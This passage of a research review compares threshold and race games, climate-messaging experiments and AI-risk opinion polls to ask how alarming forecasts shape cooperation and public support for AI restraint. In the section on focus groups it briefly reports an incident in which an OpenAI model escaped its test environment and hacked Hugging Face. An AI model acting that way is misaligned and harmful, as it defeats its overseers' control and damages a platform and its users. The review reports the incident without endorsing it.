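The last two columns explain most of the pattern. At 10%, players do better on average by risking the loss instead of paying, so the failure of all ten groups need not have been a mistake. At 50%, the two strategies have the same average payoff. A warning that raised the players' estimate from 10% to 40% would therefore give them no financial reason to pay, while one that raised it from 40% to 60% would.

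At 90%, everyone gains if the group succeeds, yet half the groups failed. A free rider whose group reaches the target keeps €40, twice as much as someone who paid a fair share. If the group falls short, the free rider keeps €4 on average and the fair payer €2. Paying is worthwhile only if it makes the difference between success and failure, so players who distrust the others, or hope the others will cover for them, pay less. A group can also leave it too late, because six players can pay at most €24 in a round. A group with €90 after nine rounds has already failed, and any further payment is wasted.

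Players may give up before that point. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, cooperative players coped better with a growing shortfall when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Free riders did not respond to these messages.

Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, ran a longer version with 286 people. On each of 28 days, players joined a new group of six and received 100 points each. If the group contributed less than 300 points in total, its members faced a 60% or 90% chance of losing the points they had kept. Each player spent two weeks at each level of risk. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% at the higher one. The average contribution rose only from 48 points to 52, but an equal share of the target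 was 50, so the small increase was enough for many more groups to reach it.

Players' expectations of one another may partly explain this response. On average, they were willing to contribute 34 points if most of their group contributed less than 50 and thought that was acceptable, and 52 points if most contributed at least 50 and thought everyone should. These shared expectations were stronger when the risk was higher. In these games, a higher probability of disaster produced more caution, but the players also knew exactly what would prevent the disaster and that it was certain to work.

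### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, withheld some of that knowledge from players. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

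Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and the threshold. In each of the other two, one student contributed far less than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided the loss, and average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77. Making both uncertain gave almost the same result as making only the threshold uncertain.

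The students' guesses about the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages, and most of the students were averse to risk. They failed because the uncertain threshold changed what each could gain by contributing. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students contribute 135 chips. The tenth can prevent a €15 loss by contributing 15 chips, which cost €6. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the person who buys it, plus the €0.05 return, which is less than an expensive chip costs. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but the other nine students get most of that.

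The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can withstand. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *R* chips wide, the chip prevents an expected loss of €15/*R*, so buying it pays only if

*R* ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to the two conditions from the earlier experiment. The five conditions had 500 students in total.

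| Possible thresholds | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second row and the third, where the theory predicted it would. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had a 20% to 70% chance of doing so. No group in the third or fourth row reached even the lowest possible threshold.

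In reality, scientists may narrow the range only after people have begun to act. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game much like Milinski's. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and others only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with the wide range received a warning that narrowed it to either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132. The share of groups that paid in at least $120 was 90% with a known target, 30% with only the widest range, 40% after the vaguer warning and 70% after the more precise one.

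With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague warning can be better than none.

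### What this means for wide ranges in AI forecasts

Honest forecasts about AI are uncertain in several ways, and the games suggest that some kinds of uncertainty matter more than others. Forecasters disagree about how many people a catastrophe would kill. This resembles the uncertain loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, which did not reduce cooperation. However, even the smallest possible loss in that experiment, €10, was more than a player's fair share of the cost of prevention. Estimates of AI risk run from effectively zero to 99%, and at the lowest values an expensive precaution would not be worthwhile. The experiment therefore does not show whether cooperation would hold up under such a wide range.

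Uncertainty about how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous resembles an uncertain threshold. If every developer knew that the next model would cross the threshold, each would know that building it meant disaster. But when the threshold could lie anywhere across several generations of models, each developer can hope that the next one is safe, while stopping would mean giving up all the profit from that model. Wishful thinking may add to the problem. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that people who share a resource of unknown size tend to overestimate it, and take too much, when the uncertainty is greater. It also points out that earlier threshold experiments gave players a known probability distribution, but AI developers have no such distribution to work from.

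Groups can still cooperate under wide uncertainty if the potential loss is large enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the range of possible thresholds that a group can tolerate widens in proportion to the loss. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, contributing enough to be safe would have been a stable outcome even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Developers who come to believe that crossing the threshold would probably kill them might therefore hold back without knowing where it is, provided they trust one another to do the same.

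If forecasters invented a precise danger line to encourage cooperation, it would lose its influence once people doubted the science behind it or a developer crossed it safely. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so joining is in a country's interest as long as others join. Governments could likewise set a fixed limit on AI development and penalize anyone who exceeded it, so developers would know exactly where the penalty began even if the danger threshold remained unknown.

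### A technology race with private risk

In climate games, players pay for safety but get no reward for being first. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added that reward in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analyzes the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

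Winners could lose everything they had earned in the race if they had made unsafe choices. The probability of this setback was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 45% chance of losing those earnings. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, and 64% of the time at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

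The payoffs help to explain why. These are the average earnings, in units, from a nine-round race, the expected length:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching a rival who always plays safe or always plays unsafe is better than always doing the opposite, so raising the maximum from 60% to 90% doesn't change the better strategy against either rival. Players could also limit their own risk, because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and in a nine-round race with a 90% maximum it carries only a 10% chance of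 a setback.

The difference between 10% and the higher risk levels is weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that players in the first two groups had not behaved as the model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

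The rival's choice in the previous round was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the association among players who had just played safe themselves was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

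The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option mainly when both players had just played safe, and this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analyses behind any of these findings in advance, and they warn against reading the findings as cause and effect.

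The risk in this game was also private, so a reckless winner could lose everything without harming the rival, as when a company ruins itself with a faulty product. An AI catastrophe would harm the careful company too. In Szekely and colleagues' game, where the whole group shared the danger, raising the risk from 60% to 90% made people noticeably more cooperative. The two games differ in too many other ways to show that sharing the risk explains the different results, but the null result in the race is poor evidence that AI developers would ignore a higher risk to everyone.

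### From students to executives

A game with a £2 prize cannot show how executives would behave with billions of dollars and their own lives at stake. Small stakes might make players more reckless, because losing hardly matters, or more generous, because cooperation costs so little. Multiplying every payment by a million would leave the theoretical predictions unchanged for players who care only about average earnings. The games are therefore more useful for showing how incentives can lead well-informed people to a bad outcome than for predicting how often that will happen.

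*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 sources on climate games. Ninety-two used only students, while 21 included people of direct interest, such as policymakers or workers in affected industries. Most games asked players to pay into a fund, although cutting emissions often means giving up something profitable. In nearly all of them, players began with no history of cooperation or conflict. AI companies differ from these players in both respects, because restraint would mean forgoing profits and they are already competing. In two studies the review cites, how much people cooperated in a game poorly predicted whether they would donate to reduce real emissions.

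Executives and governments also act on behalf of others. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* studied this in a version of Milinski's game where players chose representatives, but all 630 participants were undergraduates. Unlike players in most of these games, companies and states can bargain for months, sign contracts and inspect one another, which could make cooperation easier than it was for strangers at separate computers.

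Researchers have occasionally tested decision-makers themselves. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, more than half of them negotiators and eight of them heads of delegation. The policymakers estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, then saw what climate models predicted. A group of European MBA students began with similar estimates but ended up closer to the models than the policymakers did after seeing the forecasts. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how far an accurate forecast would change the beliefs of people in power. Whether a change in beliefs would change what they do is a separate question.

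## Climate change: experiments and surveys on alarming messages

In the climate games, players learned the probability of disaster from the instructions. The public learns about the real danger from headlines and campaigns. The people who write these disagree about how alarming they should be, because some think fear makes people act and others think it makes them give up.

### The case for and against alarm

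Critics of alarm argue that people who think a problem is too big to solve have no reason to try. The communications agency Futerra tells campaigners that "Hell doesn't sell". It accepts that scenarios of catastrophe may be accurate but thinks they have not changed behavior nearly enough. It recommends describing an attractive low-carbon future instead. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, report two studies of climate images and symbols. Frightening ones attracted attention but generally failed to engage people personally, while unthreatening ones related to everyday concerns tended to work best. Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, cite this work among warnings that fear makes the problem look insurmountable and leaves people feeling helpless.

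Frightened people may also reject the evidence, as the extended parallel process model predicts. The social psychologist Robb Willer and a colleague found that dire messages could lead people who strongly believe the world is stable and fair to discount the evidence for global warming (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*).

Defenders of alarming messages reply that people who feel safe have no reason to make sacrifices. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether good news would motivate people better. Global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014, for what they describe as the first time in 40 years. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk,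 less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The main reason to expect optimism to work was that it would make people feel more able to solve the problem, but it did not. This comparison cannot show whether the optimistic message lowered motivation or the pessimistic one raised it.

### A trial in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of climate messages, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they tested 59,440 people online in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and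 whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media.

The last task measured effort. Participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they finished, the researchers paid for a real tree.

| Outcome | Scale | Largest gain over the control group | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 0 to 100 | 2.3% | Making climate change feel closer |
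| Support for climate policies | 0 to 100 | 2.6% | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future |
| Willingness to share information | Yes or no | 12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | 0 to 8 | None | Nothing |

The gloomy message was the best of the 11 at getting people to share information, and it worked even on people who mostly doubted climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. This group was probably a minority, since belief averaged about 86 out of 100, and the message did not lower average policy support.

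A message can increase sharing but reduce tree planting because people may judge the two acts differently. Suppose people act when the perceived threat, multiplied by the share of it they think the act will remove, is worth the effort. If a message doubles the perceived threat but makes planting a tree seem a third as useful, the value of planting falls to two thirds of what it was. Sharing takes one click and might influence many people. If the message doesn't change how useful sharing seems, the value of sharing doubles.

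Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest this kind of helplessness as one possible explanation. Another is that the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may have had limited time for a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other exercises increased planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Two of the exercises that reduced planting, the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, were not gloomy, so despair is unlikely to explain all of the reductions.

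People may also have felt that they had done their part by the time they reached the tree-planting task, which always came last. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because participants who shared information or supported policies also tended to plant more trees. But that correlation doesn't rule out this explanation, since people who care about the climate would probably do more of everything.

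In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as "the messages will have no effect". This is a reason to be wary of confident advice from either side of the dispute. Accurate personal figures may not help much either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their own carbon footprints did not change their behavior, much as genetic risk estimates barely changed what patients did.

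### Kinds of hope and doubt

Hope can encourage people to work on a problem or to leave it to someone else, and doubt can make them try harder or stop trying. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) distinguished these attitudes in a 2013 survey of 1,310 Americans, excluding people who were very sure that global warming was not happening. The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each attitude and both support for climate policies and willingness to take political action.

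| Attitude | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.30 to −0.44 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | −0.30 to −0.44 |

Constructive hope was more strongly linked to willingness to act among people who also had more constructive doubt. The people most willing to act tended to think that humanity could solve the problem but was not yet doing enough.

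The survey does not show that fatalism made people less willing to act. People who already dislike climate policies may say it is too late because that justifies their opposition. The results were similar after controlling for political ideology, but ideology is only one reason to dislike a policy. The measure of fatalistic doubt also included the view that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature", which someone could believe without despairing. False hope and fatalistic doubt had a correlation of 0.64, so people who said that nothing could be done also tended to say there was no need to worry, which sounds more like dismissing the problem than being overwhelmed by it.

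### How many people think it is too late

Recent surveys give very different figures for climate fatalism. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) covers 23,704 adults in 31 countries. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians. Three other surveys asked Americans related questions: YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*; Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues' *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026); and Kennedy and Pula's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026).

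| Where and when | View | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 countries, early 2026 | Climate change is beyond our control and it is too late to do anything | 25% (48% disagree) | Ipsos |
| United States, early 2026 | The same | 21% (48% disagree) | Ipsos |
| United States, December 2025 | It is too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% | YouGov |
| Canada, August–September 2025 | Climate action no longer matters | 11–12% | Ross |
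| United States, November 2025 | Feels hopeless about global warming | 40% | Leiserowitz and colleagues |
| United States, March 2026 | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | About 60% | Kennedy and Pula |

More Americans told Ipsos that it is too late to do anything about climate change than told YouGov that it is too late to avoid the worst effects, although anyone who holds the first view should also hold the second. The wording probably explains the difference. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and those who think climate change is natural could agree that it is "beyond our control". YouGov asked people to choose among several views, and 40% chose the view that the worst effects can be avoided only with drastic change.

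Pessimism about what governments will do is much more common than fatalism, and pessimists often support action. Kennedy and Pula found that the share of Democrats who expect countries to do too little rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. In the same 2026 survey, 87% of Democrats said the federal government was doing too little, so at least 56% held both views, or about four in five of the pessimists. This overlap doesn't show that pessimism makes people want more action, because the Trump administration withdrew from climate agreements and weakened emissions rules between the two surveys, which could have caused both opinions.

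People also overestimate how many others have given up. Ross found that Canadians estimated the share of "doomers" in their country at 42%, more than three times the true figure. This mistake could discourage people who are not fatalists themselves, just as players in the threshold games had less reason to pay if they expected the others not to.

In July 2025, the prominent scientist and environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. About 18% of Canadians later remembered the interview's headline. Just over half of those had discussed it, and the most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Nobody has shown whether they then did less about climate change, and Ross calls for research on the question.

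### "Twelve years left"

The best-known climate deadline comes from an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC reported that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains that news headlines took the lower end of this range and presented it as the time left to avoid catastrophe.

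Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, explained the calculation in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). The best estimate was that the world had warmed by 1°C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2°C per decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2040. But warming might already have reached 1.2°C and be rising by 0.25°C per decade, in which case the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years.

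The report also said that emissions fall by about half by 2030 in scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Some people took this to mean that the world had 12 years to act. Allen replied that cuts had to begin immediately and that missing the 2030 target would not mean the battle was lost. The report did not describe a sudden jump in harm at 1.5°C.

Later versions were more alarming. Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, quotes the headline "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months" and describes a clock counting down to the second. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a deadline that had just passed, set in a 2017 essay by seven prominent climate figures, "Three years to safeguard our climate".

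Asayama and colleagues link the 12-year headlines to school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The timing makes some influence plausible, but Greta Thunberg began the first school strike two months before the report came out. Asayama and colleagues also fear that deadlines will backfire. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop trusting climate scientists. Politicians may move the deadline instead of meeting it, for example by letting temperatures exceed the limit for a while and promising to bring them down later.

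The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment on the related worry that deadlines make people despair. More than 1,000 people took part online, according to The Swaddle. Those who read an article with the 12-year deadline saw climate change as more threatening and were more likely to want governments to prioritize it. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together, the opposite of what critics had predicted. A deadline may encourage people because it implies there is still time. The experiment could not test whether people lose trust once a deadline has passed.

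Giving a date as the time left, rather than as a calendar year, can also add urgency without exaggerating. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that readers engaged 25% more with an article when it did this. The 12-year slogan overstated how close the danger was, but many people overestimate how much time is left. A study described in AlphaGalileo's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds* found this error among both British members of parliament and voters.

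Forecasts about AI can lose their ranges and probabilities in the same way. A 10% chance of a takeover within a year could easily become "one year left" in a headline. If the year passed without a takeover, many people would wrongly conclude the forecast had failed.

### Where climate differs from AI

Each additional half degree of warming does more damage, so someone who is certain that warming will pass 1.5°C still has good reason to keep it below 2°C. Rational fatalism is therefore a weak argument against cutting emissions. It has more force when the harm is extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

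Emissions also come from billions of people. Allen puts the average European's fossil emissions at about seven tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the world emits about 40 billion tonnes. That person's share is about one part in six billion, so planting a tree might feel futile. By contrast, a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and each can change the risk noticeably. The climate experiments are therefore a better guide to how voters might respond to warnings about AI than to how executives might. Executives can still feel powerless, but usually because of what rivals may do.

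Scientists agree about the basic climate forecast, though they are unsure exactly how fast the world will warm. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a review in which six studies found that 90% to 100% of climate scientists were convinced that humans are causing global warming. According to *I have no future*, a commentary on climate "doomism", climate fatalists are also mistaken about the science, because people can still do much to limit warming. AI fatalists are harder to correct because AI experts disagree far more widely.

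## AI: message experiments and opinion polls

Researchers have tested far fewer messages about AI than about climate change, and nearly all of the tests measured what people thought afterwards, not what they did. There are many more opinion polls, which show that most Americans see some danger to humanity from AI and want AI companies to be more careful, but few put AI among their main political concerns.

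### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran an experiment comparing frightening and hopeful messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future systems could cause a catastrophe because people misused them or nobody could control them. The frightening article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

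The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. The question about the pause came from a poll by Rethink Priorities (2023).

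All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. Feeling hopeful does not seem to explain its lead, since people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. This resembles the health experiments, in which a threat persuaded people more when they also heard that the precaution was effective.

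The explanation is tentative because the experiment did not vary efficacy separately. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Johanna advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, there was no sign that fear made people give up. Readers of both the frightening article and the hopeful one were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risk.

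### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a live argument in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

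The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates:

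| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so higher estimates did not come with less interest in prevention.

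The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 95% could therefore be alarmed by that scenario without despairing, because they might still believe that a law would remove most of the danger.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but did not make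 them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe.

A different criticism is that warnings of extinction fail to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for stricter AI policy, make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that the warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. As evidence, they point out that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and that very few people searched online for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

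They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

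This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them works. Participants had to call some of the 18 messages the least compelling, even if all of them, or none, had made them ready to protest. There was no control group, and nobody had the chance to sign a real petition. In Johanna's experiment, which had a control group, an article about catastrophe raised support for a pause. The claim that people shut out reminders of death also fits poorly with the health experiments, in which frightening messages had a positive effect on average.

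The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message. But even the top-ranked theme may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but usually thought retraining was their own responsibility.

An actual incident may persuade people more than a prediction does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second round replaced these with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.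 Engagious calls the persuasive effect sizable but gives no figures, and other parts of the script also changed between the rounds.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed safeguards, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In the second round, some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules, while conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men also worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Most of those men favored a binding international agreement rather than concluding, as the replacement argument would suggest, that restraint was pointless.

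### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Several polls followed within weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) both describe a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults taken September 13–15. The other main sources are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which covers an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults.

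| Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none | The Express Tribune; Landymore |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Is AI good enough that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Express Tribune |
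| What should US companies do? (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too fast, about a quarter at the right pace, 8% too slow | Labow |

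Support for a halt depends heavily on the wording of the question. Almost half of Americans chose a pause when the alternative was to continue, but fewer than a third chose to stop when slowing down was also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Advocacy groups get higher figures with statements that are easy to agree with. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

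People who see more danger seem more willing to restrict AI, though the published figures compare only large groups. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 58% wanted a pause. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figures were 60% and 44%. Party loyalty could explain both differences, since Trump opposes a slowdown.

Many people favor precautions without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% were unconcerned about human survival and only 9% opposed independent safety standards. Even allowing for those with no opinion, at least 11% of Americans must have been unconcerned but still supported the standards, which is more than two-fifths of the unconcerned. A lower estimate of the risk would therefore not necessarily reduce public support for such rules by much.

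### Changes over time

The September polls cannot show that the warnings made people more cautious, because pollsters had asked few of these questions before in the same words. Support for caution was already high. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives a figure of 71% from a May 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov. That is higher than AP-NORC's 64% in September, though different pollsters often get different results.

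The questions that pollsters have repeated over the years are about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It hardly changed over the next three years, while AI became far more capable, and was 52% again in June 2026.

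Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. After the September warnings, the figure was 53%. Either the warnings did not change how people expected AI to affect their own lives, or people judge those effects separately from the risk to humanity, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

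### Whether people think it is inevitable

The best evidence on perceived inevitability comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it. Respondents said whether they thought that two kinds of AI would be developed or prevented:

| Kind of AI | Will be developed | Will be prevented | Not sure |
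|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level (matches skilled humans across many tasks) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Superhuman (far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) | 67% | 23% | 11% |

Just under two-thirds also supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least three in ten must have expected superhuman AI and still supported a pause. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to expect superhuman AI (77%, compared with 54% of those who knew least) and to support strong regulation.

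This is evidence against the idea that people who see a technology as inevitable stop wanting to control it. But people can expect superhuman AI to arrive someday and still think a pause would make it safer. Respondents were not asked whether a pause would work, so the survey cannot show how many of them are fatalists.

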